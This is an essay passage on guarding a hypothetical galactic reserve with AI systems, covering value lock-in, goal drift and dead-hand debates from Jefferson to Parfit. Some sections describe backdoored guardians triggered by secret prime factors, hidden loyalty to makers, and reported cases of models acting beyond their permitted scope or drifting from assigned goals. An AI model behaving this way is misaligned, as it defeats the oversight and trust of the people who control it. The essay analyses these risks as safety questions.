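If a civilization expands in every direction at speed v, expressed as a fraction of light speed, the share of its final volume that can exchange n successive one-way messages with home after being colonized is 1/(1 + vn)<sup>3</sup>. At 90 per cent of light speed, about 85 per cent of the volume could never send even one message home, and only about 5 per cent could send a message and receive a reply. Above about 26 per cent of light speed, more than half of the volume could never send a message home.

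Colonies in closer galaxies could stay in contact for longer. Olson finds that a colony in NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light years away, just outside the Local Group, could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way before contact ended. One in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70. Inspectors in NGC 300 could therefore report on a reserve for a very long time, although each report would be 6 million years old when it arrived.

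A release that needed consent from several galaxies would run into the same limit. It would take at least two messages, a proposal and a reply, and any debate would take more. Once a veto holder had passed out of contact, nobody could ask for its consent. If the rules counted its silence as a refusal, nobody could ever lawfully open the reserve, whatever people learned. If the rules let its veto lapse, a faction could wait for the other galaxies to drift away and then persuade the few holders that remained.

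Isolation would also limit what the reserve could insure. If people in another group of galaxies discovered that their hedonium felt nothing, they could not use the Milky Way's fuel for a second attempt, or even warn its inhabitants. To insure the whole civilization, the founders would need a separate reserve in every group, each with guardians who could judge the evidence for themselves.

These limits hold only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Ord explains that whether it does depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 in the standard model. If w stayed between −1 and −1/3, the acceleration would continue and only a finite number of galaxies would ever be within reach. If w rose above −1/3, light could eventually cross any distance, and no reserve would be permanently out of an attacker's range.

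## AI systems as guardians

A guardian system is an AI system, or a group of them, that has the task of enforcing the reserve and the means to do it. Guards posted 25,000 light years from the galactic centre cannot wait for orders, and guards in a galaxy that has drifted out of contact may have nobody left to ask. They have to know what the founders wanted and keep pursuing it. AI systems might do this better than humans, who would die, change their minds and have children who disagreed with them.

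*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by AI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The full text, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), does not assume AI much more intelligent than that. It argues that such institutions are feasible but barely addresses how likely people are to build them.

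### From a stored mandate to a lasting institution

A written mandate preserves only part of what its writers thought. For example, nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about a dilemma that a new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues would instead store the mandate in a mind, which might be an emulation (a working computer copy of a human brain) or a new AI system that had discussed a wide range of borderline cases with the founders. Later guardians could describe a situation to it and ask what the founders would have wanted.

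Guardians can copy a digital mind exactly and keep the copies far apart. Suppose five sites each have an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction every year, and the survivors replace any lost copy before the next year. The chance of losing all five in any given year is one in 10 billion, which adds up to about 10 per cent over a billion years. With ten sites, the chance over a billion years falls to one in 100 billion. Guardians can also correct errors in a running program by doing each step on several machines and carrying forward the most common answer. The hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. These calculations apply only to independent accidents, because an enemy could attack every site at once.

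Exact copying keeps a stored mind from changing, but a working guardian has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the original in storage and running a fresh copy whenever a case is unclear, giving it only the information it needs to judge that case. Since the briefing might sway the copy, the institution would run many copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. A verdict that depended on the order would be a sign that something was wrong. The institution would often reset systems doing routine work to a tested state, and supervisors that had not studied the same material as deeply would check their decisions.

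The copies could then vote. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of drifting, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000 with three copies, and about once in 80 million with nine. Voting protects against random drift but, as with similar veto holders, it fails against an argument that persuades every copy.

The last step is defence against disruption. Local accidents pose little threat to an institution with spare copies of everything in many places, so the main threat is other people. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and that loyal AI systems do all its essential work, so nobody could bring it down by going on strike or refusing to fight. It could even assign an AI watcher to every person. In 2022, computer chips that could probably match the speed of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent,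 or $88,000 a year for a watcher running continuously, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, provided that the institution stopped anyone from building a rival force or escaping into unclaimed space.

They are most confident about storing the mandate and preventing disruption. They are less sure that anyone can align an AI system, which means giving it the goals its makers intend, or keep those goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability but admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. Stability for millions of years on Earth seems especially achievable to them, because an institution there could forbid all change. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at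 least 20 per cent as fairly robust.

A galactic reserve is harder to protect than a stagnant Earth. Finnveden and colleagues would prefer one central source to interpret a complicated mandate, because guardians that each relied on their own interpretation might fight one another. But if conversion can take less than a century, each of 18 million or more guard posts needs its own stored judges. A ruling at one edge of the galaxy takes 100,000 years to reach the other, so the founders would have to decide in advance how two posts should settle conflicting rulings.

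### Constitutions and treaties that AI systems enforce

In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes how a government could use these methods to enforce a constitution. It would train an AI system to understand the constitution and to want it enforced. The system might then run the country, or the government could build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the system in a dispute. The government would store copies of the original AI system in several places and reload it to check that the working systems had kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to tell the Supreme Court what they meant.

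AI enforcement would remove some of the weaknesses of a written clause. Unlike the judges in Ecuador, an AI court with its own robots could close an oil well itself. If a president tried to open the reserve during an emergency, an AI army would refuse to help. But AI systems that enforced the founders' intentions would also preserve their mistakes. Madison and Hamilton signed a constitution that protected the import of slaves until 1808, and a system that enforced it exactly as they meant it would have protected the trade too.

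Two countries could bind themselves by treaty in much the same way. Each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police systems would obey the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers could read an AI system's goals directly through interpretability, the study of its internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could design an AI system together, build their compromise into its goals and give it the weapons to enforce that compromise.

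A treaty of this kind could hold the hedonists to the bargain behind Bostrom's preserve. If every ship carried systems that would refuse to attack the Milky Way, the hedonists could not take it even after they held the other galaxies. Inspectors would have to finish before the ships left, because a report from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to arrive. They would also have to examine every machine that could fight or build others that could, because a single missed factory could produce a disloyal army.

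### A short mandate and a hard case

A mandate for the guardian of the Milky Way might begin like this:

1. Stop anyone from converting matter or energy inside the boundary. Conversion means rebuilding matter, or spending energy, mainly in order to produce as much valuable experience as possible.
2. Let residents live as they choose and have children of any kind, including digital ones.
3. Use the least force that will stop a conversion. Do not govern residents in other matters, and do not act outside the boundary except against an attack that has begun.
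4. If a case is unclear, stop only the steps that nobody could reverse, and put the case to the stored judges.
5. Obey any release that follows the founders' rules.

The first clause depends on what the builders are trying to do. If it depended on what they achieved, a guardian that decided hedonium felt nothing could conclude that building it was not conversion, and let a faction fill the galaxy with it.

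Suppose the residents of one star system want to use a fifth of their star's output to create a trillion happy digital minds. The minds would work, argue and make friends, and could move away if they liked. Some residents want descendants, while others think happy lives are good and want as many as the star will support. The second clause seems to allow the project, but the first might forbid it, depending on whose motives count.

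Under the fourth clause, the guardian would let the residents build the computers, which they could later take apart, but would ask them not to start the minds, because switching the minds off would kill them. It would then wake, say, 99 judges. A third would hear the residents first, a third would hear their opponents first, and the rest would get a summary written by other copies. If 95 approved and the speaking order made no difference, the project could go ahead. If most judges sided with whoever spoke first, the mandate would not settle the matter. The guardian could then allow a million minds and postpone the rest, which would frustrate the residents but still let them create the other minds later.

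I expect the judges would approve, because the founders wanted to leave room for different lives and these minds would have lives of their own. Gradual changes after the approval would be a harder test. Suppose that every few centuries engineers halve the energy each mind needs by removing a little memory, language or choice, and the residents double the population. After 40 rounds, the same fifth of the star's output would run about 10<sup>24</sup> minds with almost nothing in them except pleasure. A limit on energy use would protect the other four-fifths, but it wouldn't prevent this change, because the residents would never have exceeded it. A guardian that compared each request with the previous one would see only a small efficiency gain, but a newly woken judge that compared the latest minds with those in the original application would see that the residents had built hedonium.

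### Wrong goals from the start

Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, but they argue that a lasting institution needs to solve only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and their goals would only need to be close to the founders', since a guardian that stopped every obvious conversion could misjudge a few borderline ones without failing. The builders could also use very slow methods, such as studying every part of one system's internal workings, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals.

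The reply about slow methods fails for a guardian that is not dominant. Hedonists outside the boundary would keep improving their AI, and a guardian that stayed at human level for safety would eventually face opponents it could not understand. It could safely stop upgrading only when the outsiders could make no further improvements. But each upgrade might introduce a fault that nobody noticed. If the chance of this were 0.1 per cent per upgrade, the chance of at least one such fault after 100 upgrades would be nearly 10 per cent.

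### Learning that changes the guardian

An AI system's goals may not be stored in a separate file that its makers can lock. In people, values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so new experiences can shift them. Finnveden and colleagues see a particular danger when a goal depends on a concept that changes. The sample mandate protects "residents". If the guardian came to believe that digital minds feel nothing, it might stop counting them as residents and allow someone to switch off a city, even though the mandate's wording had not changed.

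Finnveden and colleagues note that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from disturbing arguments, or halt progress in philosophy altogether. That might suit founders who wanted nature left alone, but it would defeat the purpose of a reserve meant as insurance, because somebody has to consider evidence that the earlier conversion was a mistake. The founders could avoid part of this difficulty by having the AI guardian protect the boundary, which wouldn't require a view on hedonism, while people weigh the evidence and decide whether to release the reserve.

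The remedies for drift may also be cruel. Waking 99 judges for a week and then shutting them down might be harmless, or it might be close to killing them. Finnveden and colleagues note that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, though it might be possible to design AI systems that resets would not harm. A civilization that set up a reserve because it was unsure which things can feel would have particular reason to worry about this.

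### Hidden loyalties

A guardian's makers could give it a secret instruction to obey them. Copying and error correction would then preserve that instruction as faithfully as the mandate to protect the reserve, and a vote among the copies would not expose it, since every copy would have the same instruction.

Testing might also miss a backdoor in the guardian. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a system that behaves well except when it receives an input that testers cannot produce. In their example, the input is the two prime factors of a very large number. Finding the primes may be impossible in practice, but anyone who has them can check them with one multiplication. They describe a system that conceals its own aims, but a dishonest maker could use the same trick. The maker would choose two primes, publish only their product and train the guardian to hand over the reserve to whoever supplied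 the primes. Testers would not trigger the handover, however many cases they tried.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest putting a system under supervision whenever it meets an input recognizably unlike anything in its tests. They also suggest searching the system for the hidden goal, which might work if interpretability improved enough. Rival groups could examine every stage of the training, since hedonists and settlers would each be looking for a hidden goal planted by the other. The supervisors should come from a different maker, or the same two primes might trigger them too.

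### Reading the mandate too literally

A guardian that cared only about preventing conversion could do so most reliably by killing everyone who might attempt it. The third clause of the sample mandate rules this out, but a guardian that read the clause literally could look for gaps in it, for example by deciding that an attack had "begun" when a child first read a book about hedonism. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, for instance because nothing explicitly forbade it, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

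The stored judges are meant to reject absurd readings of a clause because they understand why the founders wrote it. But a judge free to look past the words could also decide that the founders would have wanted hedonium if they had known more. The founders would have to choose how much of this freedom to allow, and I think they should give a judge more freedom to restrain the guardian than to permit a conversion, because a wrongly permitted conversion cannot be undone.

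### What present systems show

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents keep to an assigned goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models run a simulated investment fund. For example, they told a model to maximize profits, then sent it news and emails that favoured cutting emissions. When the instruction was brief, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift). A more emphatic instruction reduced the drift considerably. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), though every model drifted to some extent.

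Newer models drift less in the same simulation, but they can still drift when they take over work from an agent that has drifted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that all the recent models tested kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. When the models were given the record of an older model that had drifted, however, several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The effect depends on the task, since most of the models recovered in a simulated emergency room. The finding suggests a weakness in the plan to wake a clean judge, because the judge's briefing might have to include the record of a guardian that had already drifted.

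An agent's own values can also lead it to disobey its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested programming agents that had to follow a rule while comments in the code urged them to break it. When the rule put speed ahead of security and the comments appealed to security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks. It drifted little when speed and security were swapped. A guardian trained to care about happiness would be in a similar position if hedonists kept sending it arguments about the happiness it was preventing.

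Guardians may also become less safe as they gain experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models that had produced no unsafe results began to produce some once they had stored memories of earlier work. In one scenario the change was sudden. *SEABench* (2026) tests self-updating agents for drift caused by ordinary work and users' feedback, without an attacker. Both papers support returning guardians to a tested state often.

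In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, after internal tests. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and reporting its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it hard to balance this persistence with staying in scope. A guardian would need the same balance, because it must persist against a determined enemy but stop at the limits of its mandate.

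These results are good reasons not to put a present system in charge of anything irreplaceable, but they are much weaker evidence about what is eventually possible. Finnveden and colleagues consider builders who can take as long as they like and surround each system with resets, supervisors and votes, and the experiments left out most of these safeguards. Agents in the fund simulation also resisted pressure much better in the 2026 study than in the 2025 study. But keeping a goal for 30 rounds of simulated trading is almost no evidence about whether an agent would keep it for a billion years.

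### Doubts about a billion years

In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Karnofsky says technology might remove many of the obstacles that kept past rulers from freezing their societies. Rulers died, new generations replaced old ones, governments could not see everything, and the climate changed or resources ran low. Competition between societies is harder to remove, because both sides have the new technology. Karnofsky thinks it might still end if one power got far ahead, if the powers divided up the galaxy by an enforceable agreement, or if settlements were much easier to defend than to attack. He supports the general argument but calls himself "far from confident" in it.

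The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that immortality does not keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software also "rots", even though it can be copied forever. He also doubts that an AI system would keep its values in a separate module that learning could not change.

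The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Old programs usually fail because the machines and programs around them have changed, and a guardian could preserve the original machine designs along with the stored judges. But the judges would still have to understand the world after a million years of change. The comparison with firms and nations is weaker, because firms and nations could not wake their founders to consult them.

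Hanson also expects our civilization to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, whatever happens on Earth. Finnveden and colleagues treat aliens as the main exception to their argument and estimate that the first sighting is billions of years away. Either estimate is soon enough to matter for a reserve meant to last a billion years.

### The power problem

Nearly every step in the argument is easier for an institution that dominates everyone else. It can use slow, well-understood AI because it can ban better AI. It can stop other people from inventing weapons, spreading disturbing ideas or leaving. Finnveden and colleagues note that it could in principle replace the whole population with loyal systems, though they think stability would require far less. But an institution with that much power could also take the reserve, and nobody could stop it. Hanson similarly objects to MacAskill's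 hope for a long period of moral reflection because a central power strong enough to protect the reflection could instead make its own values permanent.

The trade looks especially poor for Bostrom's preserve. To dominate the hedonists, the guardian would have to be stronger than the owners of nearly 20 billion galaxies. A fault in its goals could lead to the loss of all those galaxies as well as the one it was guarding. The hedonists would be foolish to agree to this unless the guardian also protected something they needed, such as peace among themselves.

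| Design | Against a much stronger faction outside | If the guardian's goals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow guardian | Weak, unless defence is very cheap | Others might still stop or replace it |
| Several guardians that check one another | Stronger, if they act together | The rest can stop one, but a shared fault defeats them all |
| One dominant guardian | Very strong | Nobody can stop it, inside the reserve or outside |

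A narrow guardian would have sensors and enough weapons to destroy conversion machinery, but no such machinery of its own and no authority over anything else. If it turned against the founders, it could let a faction in, but the faction would still have to bring or build the machines. Outsiders with far more resources could overwhelm it, so it would suit a reserve protected by distance, or one whose neighbours have bound their armies by treaty.

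Several guardians could watch one another as well as the boundary. Suppose that three guardians each have an independent 5 per cent chance of having bad goals, and that any two can stop the third. The chance that at least two are bad is about 0.7 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a flaw in their shared training has corrupted all three, the chance rises to about 2.7 per cent. As with veto holders, making the guardians more varied would help more than adding more of them, so they should have different makers and training methods. Neighbouring posts would also have to check one another and contain any that fail, because with 18 million posts, even a one-in-a-million chance of failure per post each century would produce about 18 faulty posts a century.

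Guardians that check one another can also be too strict. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common failure in teams of AI agents, in which the checking agent rejects adequate work because it puts its own role ahead of the team's goal. A guardian assigned to find breaches might treat every new settlement as a breach, and neighbouring posts might start a war over a harmless repair. The founders could reduce this risk by requiring two posts to agree before either used force, except when a conversion was about to become irreversible.

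Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let people change the system by voting. A dominant guardian could do the same, but people could rely on their votes only if its goals had been correct from the beginning, because they would have no other way to make it obey.

I think several narrow guardians would suit most reserves best, though how narrow they can be depends on the reserve's purpose. A guardian of untouched nature needs little more than telescopes and weapons. If the founders want the fuel stored as insurance, the guardian has to dismantle stars and look after the hydrogen, so it would already control much of the industry needed for conversion.

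## When later people may release the reserve

The sample mandate for a guardian ended with an instruction to obey any release that followed the founders' rules. The founders would be writing those rules for people born thousands or millions of years after them, and it is not obvious that anyone has the right to do so. Lawyers call this the dead-hand objection, after the image of a dead owner's hand still holding property that living people need.

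### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson made the classic case against binding later generations in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789. He starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a legal right to use something and take what it produces without using it up. Jefferson argues that nobody has a natural right to leave debts attached to land after death, and that a generation has no rights beyond those of its members. He concludes that one generation is to the next as one independent nation is to another.

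Jefferson used a French table of the ages at which people died to work out how long a law could bind. He imagined a society with 23,994 births a year, in which everyone died at the ages in the table. It would have 348,417 members over 21, and half of them would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. By then, most of the people who had made a law would no longer be alive. Jefferson rounded the figure to 19 years and concluded that enforcing any law or constitution for longer "is an act of force and not of right".

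Under Jefferson's rule, a law expires once half the adults alive when it passed have died, which takes (ln 2)/m years if a fraction m of them dies each year. If only rare accidents killed people, say one in a million each year, a law could bind for about 693,000 years. If new minds doubled that civilization's population every 20 years, three-quarters of its people after 40 years would never have agreed to the law. Because Jefferson's rule counts only deaths, it would give long-lived founders nearly the same power that he denied to the dead.

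Jefferson's principle also counts against conversion. He worried that a landowner might "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come", and people who turn a galaxy into hedonium would use up what it could provide to every later generation. Jefferson wanted France's new constitution to forbid any debt that the nation could not repay within 19 years. A limit on how much of the reserve one generation may convert would protect later generations in the same way. But on Jefferson's theory the limit would lapse after 19 years, so each generation would have to adopt it again.

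Madison replied five months later, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the living have a natural title to the earth only "in its natural State". The dead improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe it to them to carry out the wishes that came with them. Debts can benefit people not yet born as well as the borrowers, as when a country borrows to repel a conquest. Madison thought the debt of the United States at the time might even be mainly for posterity's benefit. But he held that the burden on the living must not exceed the benefit they have received.

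On Madison's test, later people would owe little to founders who left the stars alone, because those founders improved nothing. Founders who dismantled the stars and stored the hydrogen would have a better claim. If their work left later people with 10 per cent more usable energy than they would otherwise have inherited, the test might justify restrictions that deprived later people of about that much energy, but hardly a ban on using any of the reserve. Generations that paid for a fleet and kept out an invader could make a similar claim.

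Madison also thought that society could not work without tacit assent, which means presuming that people accept an inherited law unless they object. Otherwise even majority rule would not bind anyone born after its adoption. But silence is good evidence of assent only when an objection could succeed. If a release needs the consent of all 100 holders, 99 of them could object to the reserve for a thousand years without ending it, and its survival would show only that one holder still wanted to keep it.

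### From Ulysses to a whole society

Founders might defend the reserve as a civilization's way of restraining itself, as Ulysses did. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out this model of self-restraint. A person who is thinking clearly at time t<sub>1</sub> expects that temptation or fear will cloud his judgement at t<sub>2</sub>, so he orders someone else to stop him from acting on what he will then want. He remains in charge of his own life because he is better able to decide at t<sub>1</sub> than at t<sub>2</sub>, and because his helpers only carry out a precise order.

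The political theorist Jon Elster analysed Ulysses in this way in a 1979 essay, but the comparison with politics is much older. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who pointed to Persian kings who could not repeal a law once they had established it. By then, Elster had come to doubt the comparison. In the book's preface, he recalls his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, objecting that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. Seip's remark would fit a founding generation that converted nearly 20 billion galaxies for its own purposes and then told its descendants to leave the last one alone.

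In the doctoral dissertation *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) rejects this criticism's assumption that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. If Rothwell is right, a reserve could be a real commitment even though its founders were binding other people. The founders would still have to explain where they got the authority to do that.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today. As Kis reports it, he answers that a crowd cannot decide anything until it has settled on a way of deciding. If every losing side could reopen the voting rules, nobody would get a result. Founders who make those rules hard to change therefore help later people to govern themselves.

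The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron disagrees. In *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), he attacks the comparison with Ulysses, and Kis gives Waldron's arguments in detail. Waldron says that Holmes has defended only the choice of a procedure, under which any result is valid, whereas precommitment in the strict sense rules out a particular result. Holmes's argument therefore supports entrenching stable rules about who votes on a release and how to count the votes, but it doesn't support entrenching the ban on conversion, because the ban exists to prevent one result.

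Waldron's main objection to the Ulysses analogy is that Ulysses is one man who will be weak for an hour, while a society consists of people who disagree in good faith for generations. He sees no reason to treat the founders' majority as the true voice of the community and a later majority as mad. A hedonist who has studied consciousness for 400 years is not much like Ulysses under the Sirens' spell. Waldron adds that Ulysses' crew had a precise order, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles. The crew could see when the ship had passed the Sirens' island. A guardian must use its own judgement to decide whether a trillion happy minds are settlers or hedonium, so the founders have given it some of the power to govern.

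Kis accepts both differences between Ulysses and a society, but points out that they would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. A majority of representatives can disagree with a majority of citizens, and representatives do not take orders from voters. Kis therefore drops the assumption that later people will be irrational. He argues that some procedures are more likely than others to allow correct decisions, and that sensible people can bind themselves to a better procedure even if nobody expects to become irrational.

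This version suits a reserve well because the founders only have to claim that several careful inquiries will find the truth about hedonium more often than a single vote will. They need not claim to be wiser than their successors. The argument justifies a demanding release procedure, but it doesn't justify a reserve that nobody may ever open.

### The Russian and his wife

Value drift is harder to deal with than panic, because people whose values have changed may be thinking clearly. Verbeek (2007) considers a Ulysses who expects to keep his reason but to want something different. On the standard theory of rational choice, this Ulysses would be right to go to the Sirens, since he would be doing what he then most wanted. Elster advises him to treat the coming change like weakness of will and tie himself up anyway, which assumes that his earlier wishes should win.

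In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tests this assumption with a story about a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He signs a document that will automatically give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and to regard the man who asks as his "corrupted later self". In middle age, having lost his ideals, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

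Usually the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit compares this with a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order not to. If he then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. Similarly, if successors have the same authority as the founders had, the founders cannot make a law permanent just by writing that their successors must ignore its repeal.

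The wife can refuse her husband's request only if he is, in some sense, no longer the man she made the promise to. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe this. On his view, a person's identity over time consists of connections such as memory, character and intention, all of which come in degrees. When enough of them have weakened, it can be natural to speak of a new self, who cannot release her from a promise she made to the earlier one.

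*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) contains an earlier version of the story and compares the survival of a person with that of a nation. Both depend on continuities that can be strong or weak. A civilization ten million years after the founding might have far less in common with the founders than a middle-aged man has with his younger self. A guardian that had made its promise to the founders could then conclude that nobody alive was able to release it from that promise.

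But the same distance undermines the founders' right to bind anyone. Parfit says that a person can perhaps commit only their present self. Beck (1989) uses this principle against the example in *Parfit and the Russians*, arguing that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man gave away someone else's inheritance. The founders face the same dilemma. If they are close enough to later people to bind them, those people are close enough to release the promise, but if they are too distant, the matter they reserved belonged to others. They might answer that people inherit commitments from their parents, which Parfit thinks may make sense, but heirs who inherit a promise would presumably also inherit the right to waive it.

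Beck also observes that wives change as much as husbands do. After 20 years, the woman may be a different self from the one who promised, and so no longer bound. A guardian could avoid this by reloading its original copy, but that would not settle whether the changed husband can still release his wife from her promise. He has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories and traits, so he may keep part of his right to release her. Beck says it is "anybody's guess" whether his partial right cancels her partial obligation.

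The story leaves out why the man changed his mind. If new taxes on the land would ruin any peasant who accepted it, the young socialist would have wanted his wife to revoke the gift, and by refusing she would follow his words but defeat his purpose. If he had merely grown used to comfort, she would have a good reason to refuse. Neither self has authority simply because it came earlier or later. A better test is whether the later demand is based on a reason the earlier self would have accepted. If there were strong evidence that hedonium works, founders who wanted insurance would accept that as a reason to open the reserve, but founders who wanted to leave nature alone would not.

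If the peasants had built houses because they expected to own the land, they would also have a claim against the older man, whatever had become of the younger one. Settlers in a reserve would have the same kind of claim against anyone who wanted to release it, but if the reserve were empty, nobody would have such a claim.

### The choice that conversion removes

The asymmetry argument for a reserve is that later people can still convert a galaxy if waiting proves to be a mistake, but they cannot reverse a mistaken conversion. The same reasoning applies to the young Russian, who gave his land away for good. He would have been easier to defend if he had only asked his wife to stop him from selling it before he was 50, because the older man would still have had an estate to decide about.

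In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill makes a general case for keeping options open. He recommends delaying large-scale settlement and mining in space, and suggests that new laws could require international agreement for any claim to resources outside the solar system. He thinks people are not yet wise enough to know how to use those resources.

The asymmetry argument is a better answer to Jefferson than the Ulysses model because it doesn't rely on the authority of the dead. Each living generation has its own reason to keep the reserve, because its successors have as good a claim to choose as it does.

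Supporters of conversion can reply that permanent protection also removes a choice. If the release procedure would approve only one justified release in a hundred, the founders have left later people about a hundredth of the choice they claim to have preserved. The argument for preserving choice therefore supports only a reserve that later people can open, and it weakens as release gets harder. It also applies equally at every date, since waiting always leaves the next generation with more options than converting would. A generation that gave the argument unlimited weight would never convert anything, however good its evidence, so a release rule has to state how much evidence is enough.

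They can also reply that if the theory is true, delay loses welfare. Stars waste only a millionth of their fuel in 10,000 years, but if 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> lives are at stake in the Milky Way, that millionth is 5 × 10<sup>41</sup> lives, and no later decision can bring them back. People who believe that never existing harms nobody will count this as a much smaller loss than a hedonist does. Even for the hedonist, a mistaken conversion is a much larger mistake than a mistaken delay of 10,000 years, because it uses up the whole star instead of a millionth of it. The gap narrows as the delays accumulate, unless the guardians have stored the fuel.

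### Expiry and renewal

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should be explicitly temporary, with a reauthorization clause that ends them after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. He quotes Jefferson's letter in support and cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a successful example. Governments created Intelsat under interim agreements. After five years they began to negotiate definitive ones, which came into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

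An expiry date works well for a law that grants a power, because a lapse is easy to reverse. If a parliament lets the police search homes without a warrant for one year and then forgets to renew the law, it can restore the power a week later. But if a ban on conversion lapsed for a week, a faction with its machines in position could start converting the reserve, and no vote could reverse what it did. Intelsat's members also had a common interest in reaching some agreement, since a global network is of little use to countries that cannot agree to share it, whereas a hedonist faction would want the negotiations over a reserve to fail.

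Jefferson and Madison disagreed about whether laws should expire automatically. Jefferson argued that a power to repeal laws is no substitute for automatic expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from repealing a bad law. Madison answered that the same obstacles could stop a majority from renewing a good one. He also feared that fixed expiry dates might leave a country temporarily without a government and would create factions that might not otherwise exist.

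Suppose that a large majority always wants to keep the reserve, but war, deadlock or trickery prevents renewal 2 per cent of the time. The reserve then has a half-life of about 3,400 years with a vote every century, but only about 650 years with Jefferson's 19-year term.

The founders of a reserve would do better to set its term in years than in computation. MacAskill suggests that a law might expire after a certain amount of computation, so that its term reflects how much thinking has taken place. This makes sense in a society of fast digital minds, but a faction with spare fuel could run pointless calculations to bring the date forward.

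They could still set expiry dates for the guardians' powers while leaving the ban in force until people lifted it. For example, ten guardians could each have authority to search ships for a century at a time. If their terms ended ten years apart, one failed renewal would leave nine guardians at work.

Jefferson complained that a well-organized minority can keep an unpopular law in force, and the same could happen with a ban that lasts until people lift it. Compulsory reviews would help because citizens would not need to organize a campaign just to raise the question. For example, the guardians might have to hold a vote on the reserve every thousand years, and the reserve would stay closed if the vote was tied or did not take place.

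The founders would also have to stop each review from setting a longer wait before the next. MacAskill imagines a global convention that meets for a month and adopts a constitution for one year, after which people negotiate again. Jacob Watts, the reader who doubted that reflection would sustain itself, pointed out that this could equally describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. A maximum of a thousand years between reviews would prevent this as long as nobody could change it.

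### Delays, portions and separate groups

Waldron thinks a delaying procedure is enough to deal with panic and temptation. A delay also interferes less with self-government than a supermajority requirement does, because the majority gets its way in the end. Votes held centuries apart would test whether support for a release lasts. The founders could add a waiting period after the final vote, during which opponents could examine the evidence and a simple majority could cancel the release.

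Longer delays are not always safer. To minds that think a million times as fast as humans, 10,000 years would seem like ten billion. That would give them plenty of time to find a mistake in the theory, but also for their values to become quite different.

The guardians could also release the reserve in small portions. They could release one star, spend 10,000 years looking for mistakes, and then release twice as many each time they found none. Releasing all 200 billion stars in the Milky Way would take 38 approvals and about 380,000 years. After 30 approvals, people would have converted about a billion stars, or half of 1 per cent, so if they discovered a mistake by then, nearly all of the reserve would still be intact.

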